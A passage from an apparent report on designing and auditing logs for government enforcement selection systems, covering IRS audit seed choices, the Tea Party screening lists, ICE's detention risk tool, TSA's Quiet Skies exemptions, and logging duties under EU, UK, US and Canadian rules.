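The contractor also found a coding error that had gone unnoticed since 2010. The program should have used each random number once, in order, but for most returns it jumped back to an earlier place in the file and reused numbers. TIGTA still considered the selections random, though some differed from those the sampling plan would have produced. Because the replay reproduced the error, it could not show on its own that the program departed from the plan. Someone has to compare the code with the written rules to check that, so the archive needs both.

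### Trying seeds until the right name survives

The IRS did not have enough staff to audit every return it had drawn. In May 2019 it decided to cut the 2017 sample from 11,581 returns to 8,607, and that November to 4,000. In December 2020 it decided to cut the 2019 sample from 10,954 to 4,000. It made these cuts through new random draws with new seeds, and officials did not document the seeds before drawing.

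TIGTA watched an official rerun the cuts with the seeds the IRS said it had used, and the rerun selected the same returns. This proves that those seeds produced those lists, but not that they were the first seeds anyone tried.

An official who wanted to keep one particular taxpayer in the sample would probably need to try only a few random seeds. The 2019 sample kept 4,000 of 10,954 returns, so if every return had the same chance of being kept, that chance was 36.5 per cent. The average number of tries needed is 1 divided by that chance, or 2.7, and the official would have a 90 per cent chance of success within five. For 2017, a single cut from 11,581 returns to 4,000 would take 2.9 tries on average. Because the IRS made that cut in two steps, the official would need an average of 1.3 tries for one and 2.2 for the other, or 3.5 in all.

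Someone trying different seeds would need only 1.6 tries on average to get a friend out of the 2019 sample. Keeping five chosen opponents in it would take about 150 tries, which a short program could run. In either case, rerunning the selection with the final seed would still reproduce the sample exactly.

TIGTA found no misconduct. Charles Rettig, who ran the IRS when it made the cuts, said he had never told anyone to add or remove a taxpayer, and the statisticians said no manager had told them to include one. But TIGTA warned that the seeds could have been chosen to keep specific taxpayers in, and said it was taking further steps to examine how officials had picked the seeds. The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* went further than TIGTA, reporting that the audits "were not the result of any misconduct" by the IRS.

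It does not seem to have answered that question publicly. The inspector general's message in TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) lists the review among the office's highlights but doesn't mention the seeds, and there appears to be no later report on them.

The IRS kept auditing 862 taxpayers after cutting them from the 2017 sample, because it had already found problems with their returns. Anyone who counted critics only in the final sample of 4,000 would miss any among those 862.

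### Fixing the seed in advance

IRS statisticians told TIGTA that they could choose and document seeds "in a more public fashion", for example in front of outside stakeholders. This would help only if the witnesses see the seed being generated, because an official who types one in could have tried it beforehand. Rolling dice in the room would solve that problem, provided that the agency had already frozen the code and the ordered list of candidates.

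A public source of random numbers can replace the witnesses. An agency could announce on Monday that its seed will be the winning numbers in Saturday's national lottery, written from lowest to highest. Anyone could later check that it used those numbers. The agency has to specify in the announcement which lottery counts and what happens if the organisers cancel the draw, since any ambiguity would let an official choose between several seeds. The list also has to stay frozen after the draw. Otherwise, an official who knew the seed could keep adding or deleting records near the top, changing the random number given to everyone below, until the name they wanted came up.

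Sometimes an agency has a good reason to keep its seed secret until the audits are over. In that case, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the seed but lets others check later that it wasn't changed. This is also one of the methods for showing that a log is unaltered.

The IRS could also have avoided new seeds. Every return it had selected by the normal process already had a random number, so it could have lowered the sampling rates and kept only the returns whose numbers fell below the new rates. To cut the 2017 sample to 35 per cent of its size, it would have lowered the rate in the 1-in-138 group from 0.00723 to about 0.0025, keeping a return with the number 0.00085 and dropping one with 0.006. An official might still choose the size of the cut based on whose returns it would remove, but choosing between 4,000 and 4,100 returns leaves much less room for abuse than trying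 any number of seeds.

Logging every run of the program is a useful secondary safeguard, because three runs with three seeds on one afternoon would need explaining. But the log only covers runs on the agency's own system. Someone with a copy of the list and the code could test seeds on a laptop, then run the program once at work with the seed they preferred.

### Dated rules as evidence

Most enforcement does not rely on random draws, so the history of the rules usually matters more than the seeds. The Tea Party affair shows how useful that history can be. An IRS office in Cincinnati checked applications for tax exemption, and staff used a "Be On the Look Out" list to decide which ones to send to a team of specialists. The law restricts political campaigning by exempt groups, so the office had a legitimate reason to look for it. TIGTA (2013) reconstructed how the instructions had changed.

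| Date | What staff were to look for | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2010 | "Tea Party", "Patriots", "9/12" and other political-sounding names | A manager asked a specialist to search for them |
| August 2010 | Local organisations in the Tea Party movement | Only first-line managers approved it |
| June 2011, in use but not on the written list | The same three names, an interest in government spending, debt or taxes, or criticism of how the country is run | A compilation of specialists' own methods, whose authors TIGTA could not identify |
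| July 2011 | Organisations involved in politics, lobbying or advocacy | The director of exempt organisations ordered the change |
| January 2012 | Political groups concerned with limiting or expanding government, the Constitution, or social and economic reform | The specialists changed it without executive approval |
| May 2012 | Organisations with signs of significant campaign activity | A more senior manager, who had learned of the January change after three months |

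TIGTA began its work in June 2012. If the IRS office had kept only its current list of selection criteria, the auditors would have found the May 2012 wording, which is hard to object to. The older versions showed that the office had singled out groups by name, and that the specialists had gone back to selecting groups by their policy positions six months after the director told them to stop.

The history is weakest for June 2011, when a manager asked how the office was identifying Tea Party cases and got an answer very different from the written list. When people do the screening, the rules they use can differ from the rules on file. Software makes this less likely because the archived code is the code that ran, as long as nobody selects cases outside it. The IRS later required a senior executive to approve every change to the list in advance.

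None of this proved why the names were there. Staff said "Tea Party" was shorthand for any political case, officials denied any influence from outside the IRS, and TIGTA blamed poor management.

TIGTA also examined the effect of the rules. By the end of May 2012, the specialists had received 298 applications, about a third of them from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names. A senior IRS official argued that the other two-thirds showed there was no bias. TIGTA then took random samples of applications that had not gone to the specialists, and found 16 that should have been sent to them. None of the 16 came from a group with one of the three names. If such groups had made up a third of the applications that staff overlooked, a random sample of 16 would include none of them only about one time in 650. Groups with those names were evidently less likely to be overlooked.

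But the specialists had, on average, better grounds for examining the named groups than the rest. TIGTA saw no sign of significant campaigning in 91 of the 296 applications with complete files. Only 17 of the 91 had one of the three names, which is roughly one in six of the named groups, compared with more than a third of the others.

#### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor can see what is wrong with a keyword list by reading it, but reading the thousands of learned numbers that a conventional scoring model may contain would reveal very little. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same day's data is more useful. If the old version puts 22 critics among its top 1,000 organisations and the new one puts 61, the change to the model accounts for all 39 extra critics, because nothing else is different.

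The version record should identify who asked for the new model, who approved it, and what reason they gave. It should also include the training data and settings, which may explain why the scores changed, and any test results that staff saw before approving the model. If those results listed the organisations that would move up the ranking, an auditor can establish that the staff who approved the model had seen the names.

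### A review of one side's keywords

Even a good history of the rules will mislead an auditor who reads only part of it. The 2013 audit used the section of the list headed "Emerging Issues" because the IRS said it used that section to find political cases. The word "Progressives" appeared in another section, headed "Historical". The inspector general, J. Russell George, explained this in a letter to a Senate subcommittee, TIGTA (2014). He wrote that the audit had not assessed whether liberal groups were treated differently from Tea Party groups, and that his staff had found no objective way to label groups by their politics. He added that no interview, email or other document suggested that IRS staff had used "Progressives" to pick out campaign cases during the audit period.

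Congress wanted to know about the other terms, so TIGTA did another review. *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) counted 259 criteria that the IRS might have used between 2004 and 2013, mostly about matters such as fraud and links to terrorism. It examined 17, most of which congressional staff had suggested. The 17 included "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN Successors", which point to the left, and "We the People" and "Border Patrol", which sound more right-wing.

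The IRS had dated versions of its lists of selection criteria going back to February 2004, but for 16 of the 17 criteria it had no record of which applications were selected. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had to search for likely names and request 927 files. It found 181 political cases and set aside 35 that the IRS did not appear to have handled under the criteria. Of the remaining 146, TIGTA could confirm that 83 were selected because of the criteria. The other 63 came in while the criteria were in use, but nobody could determine whether the criteria had led to their selection. The criterion "Progressive" accounted for 61 of the 146.

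The lists named groups on both sides, but TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) stressed that the 17 criteria had affected far fewer organisations than the criteria in the 2013 audit. Going only by the groups' names, the IRS had estimated in July 2012 that, of 199 applications from social welfare groups in that audit, about three-quarters were conservative and fewer than 10 were liberal.

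The delays also seem to have differed. The IRS dealt with 53 of the 61 "Progressive" cases in less than a year. Of the 298 applications from the earlier audit, 160 were still open in December 2012, and 129 of those had been open for more than a year. The IRS objected that such comparisons ignore how complicated the cases were. The rates of scrutiny are also unknown, because nobody knows how many similar groups applied on each side.

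A Senate committee spent two years on a bipartisan investigation of the IRS, but its leading Republican and Democrat still disagreed about what the investigation had found, according to Tax Notes' *Hatch, Wyden at Odds Over IRS Investigation Report Conclusions*.

TIGTA's second audit lasted from August 2013 to December 2016, partly because TIGTA had to wait for a Justice Department investigation to finish before interviewing officials. By then memories had faded, and only 3 of the 21 former employees it approached agreed to talk. If each case record had included a field for the version of the rule that flagged the application, TIGTA would have avoided most of the search for how cases were selected. The field would also have settled a dispute over terms that appeared only in a 2010 training slide. The IRS insisted that those terms had never been approved as screening criteria.

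## Recording reasons and overrides

Auditors can replay the software to see which cases it would have selected, but they can't replay an official's decisions to cross out some names and add others. The main evidence about those decisions is what people wrote down at the time.

Officials often have good reasons to override the model's recommendation. An inspector may know that a charity closed last month, or that the model has confused two people with the same name. If an agency banned overrides, its staff would have to act on mistakes they could see. But an official can also override a recommendation to pursue a critic or protect a friend, so the log has to help an auditor tell honest corrections from targeting.

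### What an override entry should contain

| Field | What to record | How an auditor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | What the system recommended, with the score and the version of the rules | To count the departures from it |
| Decisions | What each person decided in turn, ending with the final decision | To see whether a supervisor reversed an officer |
| Person | The named account that made the change | To compare how one official treated critics and others |
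| Instruction | Who asked for the change, or "own initiative" | To trace several officials' overrides to one request |
| Time | When the person opened the case and when they changed it | To spot 40 changes made in ten minutes |
| Reason | Why the person made the change | To test the explanation against the file |
| Evidence seen | The documents the person opened before deciding | To check that the person had seen what the reason relies on |

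Software can fill in most of these fields automatically, leaving the official to enter only the reason and the instruction. The instruction field is the most likely to be false, because an official who follows an improper order has a motive to omit it. The field is still worth having, because an official who enters "own initiative" will have to explain that entry if an email from the minister's office later shows otherwise.

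The log also needs an entry when a reviewer looks at a case and agrees with the system. If a reviewer removed 10 allies of the government from the list, an auditor will want to know whether she reviewed 12 of them or 200.

Staff can bypass an override log by changing the data. An official who wants to spare a friend's charity could edit its income figure and rerun the model, and the lower score would take the charity off the list. The log should therefore record any manual edit between scoring and selection as an override.

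### When all the targeting is in the overrides

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 organisations on its register, and an auditor labels 1,000 of them as critics of the government and 1,000 as allies. The model recommends inspecting 10 per cent of each group. Human reviewers then check the recommendations.

| | Critics | Allies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations on the register | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
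| Model's recommendations | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Reviewers' removals | 5 | 60 | 120 |
| Reviewers' additions | 45 | 0 | 80 |
| Final inspections | 140 (14%) | 40 (4%) | 760 (9.5%) |

Critics end up 3.5 times as likely as allies to be inspected. An auditor who examined only the model would find nothing wrong, even after carefully reading the code and rerunning the selection.

An auditor needs a record of the people reviewers removed from the model's list as well as those they added, even though only the additions lead to extra inspections. In this example, a log of additions alone would show that reviewers added 5 per cent of the critics the model had passed over, about 1 per cent of the others and none of the allies. It would not show that reviewers removed 60 per cent of the allies on the model's list, compared with 15 per cent of the others and 5 per cent of the critics.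 The removals account for 5.5 points of the 10-point gap between critics and allies, and the additions account for the other 4.5.

These counts do not establish a motive. Reviewers might have removed the allies because inspectors had visited them the year before, and might have done the same for any critic with a recent visit. The auditor needs the recorded reasons to check whether this is what happened.

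### The immigration agency's detention tool

Researchers have measured overrides unusually closely at the US immigration agency ICE. The dispute there is about how many immigrants ICE detains, not the treatment of critics, but their work shows how much an auditor can learn from a few fields and how easily an override rate can mislead.

Since January 2013, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people during their deportation cases. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, explain that it combines database records with answers from an interview. It rates each person's risk to public safety and risk of fleeing as low, medium or high. At first it could make four recommendations: detain, detain but allow release on bond (a payment the person loses if they don't turn up), release,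 or leave the decision to a supervisor. An officer must agree with the recommendation or give reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor then makes the final decision.

ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015, under Barack Obama, and the release recommendation in June 2017, under Donald Trump. Reuters reported the second change. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* says the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it made that change to align the process with an executive order on border security. In July 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested ICE's records on the tool and the decisions officers had made with it, and later went to court over the request.

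The records made it possible to date the change and measure what followed. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020) analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office. Hausman was giving evidence for the NYCLU in a lawsuit and had previously worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), but anyone with the spreadsheets could repeat his simple method. It used only six fields: the date a person's details went into the tool, the two risk ratings, the tool's recommendation, the final decision and the date of that decision. The tool last recommended release on 5 June 2017, apart from three entries in 2019 that he considered errors.

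The change mostly affected people whom the tool rated as low-risk on both counts.

| People with two low ratings | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 874 | 322 |
| Tool recommended release | 599 (69%) | 0 |
| ICE released the person | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| ICE allowed bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| ICE detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

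The tool still rated these people low-risk after June 2017. Because ICE stored the ratings separately from the recommendations, Hausman could show that ICE had changed what the tool recommended for low-risk people. If the spreadsheets had contained only the recommendations, ICE could have replied that it was arresting more dangerous people.

The figures in the declaration don't show how much of the fall in releases was due to the software, because a new government had also told officers to be stricter. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, dealt with this by looking for a sudden jump in detention on the date the software changed, since a gradual shift in officers' attitudes would not produce one. Release decisions, including release on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers continued to follow nearly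 all of the tool's recommendations to detain. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's advice, so a log needs to record every decision in the chain as well as the last. Hausman could not test whether the change affected some nationalities more than others, because the data had no demographic details.

#### What the override rates hid

According to Vice, the Department of Homeland Security reported that officers overrode nearly 22 per cent of the tool's decisions in its first year, and 7.6 per cent after ICE changed the tool in 2014. ICE had adjusted the tool to agree with its officers, so the drop does not show that officers had learned to trust it. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) cites a January 2014 memo in which ICE headquarters told field offices that it intended the changes to reduce overrides.

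Koulish and Evans found that in February 2017, New York supervisors overrode about 15 per cent of recommendations for people with a low public safety rating. In May, they overrode almost 40 per cent. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. Staff were no more willing to release people than before, but they no longer had to override the software to detain them. An auditor who sees an override rate fall should check whether the agency has changed the rules to match what its staff were already doing.

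A single override rate also combines two very different kinds of disagreement. Hausman found that before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Koulish and Calvo, who had records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, found a widening gap between people with high and low public safety ratings. Between an early version of the tool and the one in use in 2016, officers' rate of disagreement fell from 18 to 2 per cent for people with a high rating, but only from 33 to 20 per cent for people with a low one.

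Koulish and Calvo also used the dates to look for political influence. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump for president. Over the 44 days around the announcement, officers disagreed with the tool in 26 per cent of cases with a low public safety rating. The rate was 43.5 per cent on the Tuesday and 53.1 per cent on the Wednesday. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the effect was brief and only just statistically significant, and the paper's statistical model gives a much lower average for low-risk cases in the same period, 7.4 per cent. But the method would suit an audit of political targeting, where the event might be a minister's speech attacking a charity.

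#### A reason field that nobody checked

HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 report by the department's inspector general. In the two years to September 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool had recommended detaining. The inspector general sampled 266 of those releases and found that staff had not adequately justified 190. The office that oversaw the process had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else. The sample covered only releases, but an auditor looking for targeting would also check cases where staff detained people whom the tool had recommended releasing.

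ICE also failed to score a third of the people it detained in the year to September 2023. The New York office scored everyone, but the Denver office scored only about a quarter. An officer who skips the tool never has to explain an override, so an auditor should compare the number of final decisions with the number of recommendations.

### Exemption lists and Quiet Skies

An exemption list is a set of overrides that an official makes in advance. Once someone is on it, the system skips them every time, and nobody has to make or explain the decision again. Agencies can use such lists legitimately, for example to stop airport staff from repeatedly searching a traveller who shares a name with a wanted man.

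The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used a programme called Quiet Skies to choose air passengers for extra screening and surveillance. In 2025 Republicans claimed that under Joe Biden the agency had monitored a political opponent through the programme and exempted a Democratic senator's husband from it.

The opponent was Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became Trump's director of national intelligence. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Flash Report*, released by its Republican chairman, Rand Paul, found that the TSA surveilled her on at least five flights in 2024. Paul (2025) said in *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program* that this happened as she became more critical of Biden and more involved in Trump's campaign, and that the administration removed her from the programme under public scrutiny.

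Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) replied that an automated rule had picked her out. This "affiliate" rule had found information in her reservation linked to a known or suspected terrorist. TSA officials told committee staff that this person had booked her flight and that his contact details had carried over into her reservation. In September 2025 the TSA confirmed in writing that the match was automatic and that no official had influenced it. That statement carries some weight because the agency was by then under Trump and had no obvious motive to protect Biden's officials.

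Even if the TSA is right about the match, an auditor would want to know what staff did next. Suppose they normally cleared passengers within a day when the only link was somebody else's booking, but left Gabbard on the programme for weeks. The rule would have treated her like anyone else, and the targeting would lie in the staff's failure to make their usual override. To rule this out, the auditor would need a record of every affiliate match from that year, with the time and result of each review.

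The exemption covered William Shaheen, the husband of Senator Jeanne Shaheen. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul ‘just scratching the surface’ on ‘alarming’ TSA program*, the Department of Homeland Security said that former TSA head David Pekoske gave William Shaheen a "blanket" exemption even though Shaheen had flown with a known or suspected terrorist three times. Senator Shaheen responded that she had contacted the agency to ask why it kept searching her husband. She said that she had not previously heard any suggestion that he was on a Quiet Skies list, and that she knew of no action to remove him after her call. Her spokesperson told The Daily Beast that he had been through several "extensive, invasive, and degrading" searches. The TSA declined to comment. A witness at the Senate hearing wrote for AEI, a think tank, that the exemption was apparently political and had no security merit.

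The department and the senator could both be telling the truth, because an official can respond to a complaint by granting a favour that nobody requested. The entry for an exemption should therefore record both what the person asked for and what the official gave. It should also record who approved the exemption, the grounds, the end date and the checks it switches off. The agency also needs to keep the requests it refused. If ordinary travellers who complained about repeated searches also got exemptions, Shaheen's was not unusual.

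The system should keep running its rules on exempt people and log every match that it ignores because of the exemption list. An auditor could then see how often each exemption changed the outcome.

A fair comparison would cover everyone who matched the same rules. Officials linked both Gabbard and Shaheen to someone on the terrorist watchlist, but comparing only these two isn't enough because politicians picked their cases for being striking. Even Congress had trouble getting the records for everyone who matched. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee first asked for information about the programme in August 2024 and was still asking in March 2025.

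### Free text, fixed codes and links to the file

An agency can ask for the reason for an override as free text, a code from a fixed list, or a link to a document in the case file, and each format has a different weakness.

Free text can contain facts an auditor can check, such as "Office flooded on 3 April, accounts due by 12 May". But staff in a hurry will write "not suitable", and counting the reasons for thousands of overrides means reading them all.

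Codes are easy to count. In the invented example, a count might show that reviewers gave "no inspector available" as the reason for 40 of the 60 allies they removed but only 6 of the 120 others. However, a code gives no detail, and an official can choose whichever one sounds most respectable. If the list includes "other", many people will use it.

A link to a document is harder to invent afterwards, because the document has its own date and author. The link should lead to a particular letter or complaint, since an official could use a 300-page file to justify almost anything.

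In the best design, the official enters a code, a sentence with at least one checkable fact, and a link to the document that supports it. If each entry takes a minute, the 310 overrides in the example would take the regulator's staff about five hours a year. The form could also separate facts from opinions. The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* already requires law enforcement bodies to distinguish, so far as possible, personal data based on facts from personal data based on personal assessments. If a language model drafts the reason, the entry should record that, because the text may have little to do with why the official acted.

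### Whether a self-reported reason is worth having

The ACLU argues that logs are a weak check on power when officers report their own reasons. Its main example is police searches of licence-plate records. In one set of 11.4 million entries, more than 14 per cent gave the purpose only as "investigation". When a revealing entry causes a scandal, other officers learn to leave out the revealing word. The ACLU thinks requiring a case number helps little, because an officer can enter a false one and an outsider can't tell from a genuine one what the case is about. It still wants agencies to keep such logs and enforce rules about what goes in them, but it doesn't consider them a sufficient safeguard.

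This is a strong objection to trusting the reasons, but an auditor with access to the files can check them. Suppose the auditor compares the dates when the 40 allies were removed for "no inspector available" with the staff rota. If inspectors in the same area visited a lower-ranked organisation on 31 of those days, most of the explanations are false. The official who gave them will find it hard to switch to a better one, because the original entry has a date and a name on it.

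Later outcomes provide another test. Suppose reviewers said they had added all 125 organisations because they suspected fraud, and inspectors then found serious faults at only 9 of the 45 critics but 48 of the 80 other organisations. That would suggest reviewers needed much less evidence to add a critic. The result would be even more suspicious if inspectors had searched the critics' files more thoroughly, since that should have turned up more faults.

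There are no such outcomes for the allies that reviewers removed, because nobody inspected them. The regulator can fix this by inspecting a random sample of removed cases without telling reviewers in advance which ones.

Requiring a reason may also change what officials do. Hausman cites Mummolo's finding that New York police made fewer street stops after a rule change required more paperwork for each one. A larger share of their searches then found contraband, which suggests that officers had dropped some of the stops with the weakest grounds.

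A true reason can be harder to audit than a false one. Suppose reviewers added all 45 critics for filing their accounts late, and all 45 had done so. Each reason would pass a check against the file. But if the model had passed over 60 critics who filed late and 1,200 other late filers, reviewers would have added three-quarters of those critics and at most 7 per cent of the others. The auditor can discover this difference only by also examining the cases that reviewers did not add.

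### The UK drops a duty to record reasons

Section 62 of the UK's Data Protection Act required police and other law enforcement bodies to log a justification whenever someone consulted or disclosed personal data. Section 82 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed that requirement, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. Another law firm, Magrath, says the change took effect on 20 August 2025. These bodies must still keep logs, and in November 2025 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, revised the advice on logging in its *Guide to Law Enforcement Processing*.

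The case for the change is reasonable and starts from the same point as the ACLU's argument. An officer who looks up a troublesome journalist will not type in the real purpose, so the field will catch few wrongdoers, while honest officers have to fill it in for every search. The case against it is that a false justification gives investigators something to disprove. Without one, an officer questioned two years later can claim to have forgotten the reason, or study the file and find an explanation that fits.

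The gap is more awkward because the Act also requires law enforcement bodies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the data protection principles. It classes the processing of data that reveals political opinions as sensitive. Unless the person consents, a police force may process such data only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets further conditions. A force that looks up a campaigner's political activities must therefore be able to justify this, even though its log need not contain the justification.

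If a search was part of an investigation, the force can probably rely on the case file for the reason. A search without a case is more likely to be improper, and the force may have no other record of why it took place. A force can keep the reason field even if the law no longer requires it, and could limit the extra work by requiring a reason only when an officer searches without a case number. It would then have to check a sample of the case numbers, because officers could enter a false one to avoid giving a reason.

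## What laws and standards require to be logged, and for how long

An agency that logs everything described so far does much more than the law requires. The table compares the fields that a targeting audit needs with those required by the EU AI Act, the EU directive on how police handle personal data, and the US rules on federal records. None of them clearly obliges an enforcement agency to record the cases it considered and did not pursue. The police directive comes closest, because it requires police to log database searches even when they take no further action, but those logs need not include a score or an outcome.

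| What the audit needs | EU AI Act | EU police data directive | US federal records rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Unclear: depends on which "events" count | Each time someone consults a person's data, even if no action follows | Results that an agency does not act on are probably not records |
| Score | Not named, though a general log would probably include it | Not required | Required if the agency saves it and uses it officially |
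| Input data | Named only for biometric searches that find a match | Who entered which data and when, but not what a model received | Depends on use; copies of agency records used for training count |
| Version | Events that help to identify a substantial change | Not required | Code written by or for the agency, but not ordinary commercial software |
| Prompt | Not named | Not named | Required if the agency saves it and uses it officially |
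| Reason | Not named | The justification for consulting or disclosing data, but not for selecting someone | A general duty to document decisions |
| Override | Only who verified a biometric match | Changes to personal data, but not to a selection | A general duty to document decisions |
| Retention | At least six months | No fixed period | Varies; an agency can destroy some records almost at once |
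| Outside access | Regulators, and through them bodies that protect rights | The data protection authority, on request | Congress and other authorised bodies |

### What counts as an event under the AI Act

The Act's logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning uses that lawmakers thought could seriously harm people's safety or rights. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the product after its release, or monitor its day-to-day operation.

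Article 12 sets out specific fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Suppose police compare the faces of 2,000 protesters with a watchlist and get 12 matches. The log would only have to include the 12 matched faces. Leaving out the other 1,988 protects those people's privacy. But an auditor would also want to know who was on the watchlist that day, and naming the database does not preserve its contents.

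What counts as a relevant event matters a great deal for a system that scores people for investigation. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging inferences, the occasions when the model produces an output. Such a log would include low scores as well as high ones. There is a good legal argument for this, because nobody can identify unequal treatment without seeing the cases that the system passed over. However, an agency could argue that a log of errors and high scores is enough for the three tasks. Courts have not decided the question because the duty does not apply yet.

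Even a log of every inference would miss people whom officials exempted before scoring, and it might not show what reviewers did with the scores. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs are not enough to comply with the Act when people and software work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate and supervise the work. An agency that accepts this argument would log reviewers' overrides, which a product could otherwise omit and still be considered compliant.

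Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer (here, the enforcement agency) to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. Article 19 places the same duty on the system's provider. If the logs are stored on a supplier's servers, the agency should therefore make sure its contract entitles it to a full copy.

Article 26 also requires police to delete some data that could be evidence of targeting. Police who use software to search recorded images for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions the courts can review. They must request it beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. If refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. This protects the person they were looking for, but if police had made ten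 such requests about government critics, the refused requests would be some of the best evidence of targeting. An auditor might have to get the names from the authority that refused them.

### Which agencies the AI Act covers, and when

Many enforcement systems may fall outside these rules. According to *Recital 59* in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. Software that picks tax returns for audit could therefore be exempt from the logging duty, even though accusations of political targeting have often concerned tax agencies. However, a recital explains how lawmakers meant the Act to work and is not binding. The distinction is also hard to apply, because a routine tax audit can turn into a criminal investigation, and the same score may have started both.

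Recital 58 identifies public benefits as an area of special concern, so people whose payments are at stake have a better chance of protection. It refers to individuals who apply for or receive benefits, so it would be of little help to a charity that lost a government grant.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. It left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review includes law enforcement among the stand-alone systems.

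The deadline is later for systems already in use. If a public authority installs its software before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A regulator that buys a scoring system in late 2026 could therefore run it for more than three and a half years without any duty under the AI Act to log what the system does. Lawyers may disagree about whether retraining a model on new cases counts as a significant design change.

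### Search logs under the police data directive

The directive has applied since 2018, but governments have to write it into national law, so the details can differ by country. Article 25 requires police and similar bodies to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, the date and time and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. Some older systems were exempt, but the last exemptions had to end by 6 May 2026. The UK's version of this duty no longer requires the justification.

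These logs would have helped in several of the cases described earlier, because they should include searches that found nothing. The required record of alterations would expose an official who edited a friend's income figure to lower a risk score, although the directive does not explicitly require the log to keep the old figure.

The logging duty in Article 25 suits an officer who opens one file at a time better than a program that scores 100,000 people overnight. Article 25 does not specify whether the program must generate 100,000 consultation entries or just one. In either case, the log need not include each person's score or the reason the police did not pursue most of them. An auditor could establish that the police had looked at a critic, but would struggle to find the people with similar scores whom they didn't pursue.

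### US records rules and unused results

The US Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees government records, explained how the law applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. An agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Whether a prompt or an output is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it among staff.

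The National Archives advised that query results are probably not records if the agency does not act on them, and gave unused research as an example. If a language model read 6,000 charity files and recommended 300 for inspection, an agency could claim that it never acted on the other 5,700 outputs and was free to delete them.

That would be a poor reading, because the agency did rely on those outputs when it decided whom to leave alone. The guidance also requires agencies' record-keeping policies to allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people affected by government decisions. But its list of common AI uses covers research, summaries, drafting, meeting notes and editing, but not choosing whom to investigate. It also lets each agency decide what counts as a record, so officials with something to hide would make that decision first.

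Even if the outputs are records, an agency may not keep them for long. It can destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. It could therefore delete the ranking of all 6,000 charities once it had the list of 300. It can also destroy a record that it needed for less than 180 days and no longer needs, unless it has a legal or financial obligation to keep it.

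An audit trail of what employees do with AI does not become a federal record just because an agency keeps it automatically. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. This is a problem for an auditor who arrives two years later and needs the trail from before anyone had a reason to investigate.

The guidance is more helpful on code and training data. Algorithms and models written by or for an agency are federal records, though commercial products such as ChatGPT are not unless the agency significantly modifies them. Data sets kept solely for training have no general disposal schedule, so an agency must get specific permission before destroying any that are federal records. This requirement could preserve the evidence an auditor needs to check whether a model was trained on data from years when inspectors pursued critics.

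An agency can keep more than the law requires. The National Archives noted that an agency may require staff who handle freedom-of-information requests to save the prompts they use to search for documents, in case they have to explain the search in court. An enforcement agency could adopt the same rule for prompts used to sort cases. King County, Washington, already treats prompts and results as public records when they relate to county business.

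### Canada's directive and the draft logging standard

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. Karanicolas explains that it requires a risk assessment for each system and imposes heavier duties on riskier ones. He argues that risk-based rules generally deal better with predictable, measurable harms than with harm to individuals. Political targeting can easily be the second kind. If officials use a system properly for 99,950 organisations and abuse it against 50, its average performance will look excellent. An agency should therefore not skip logging individual cases because a system has a low risk rating.

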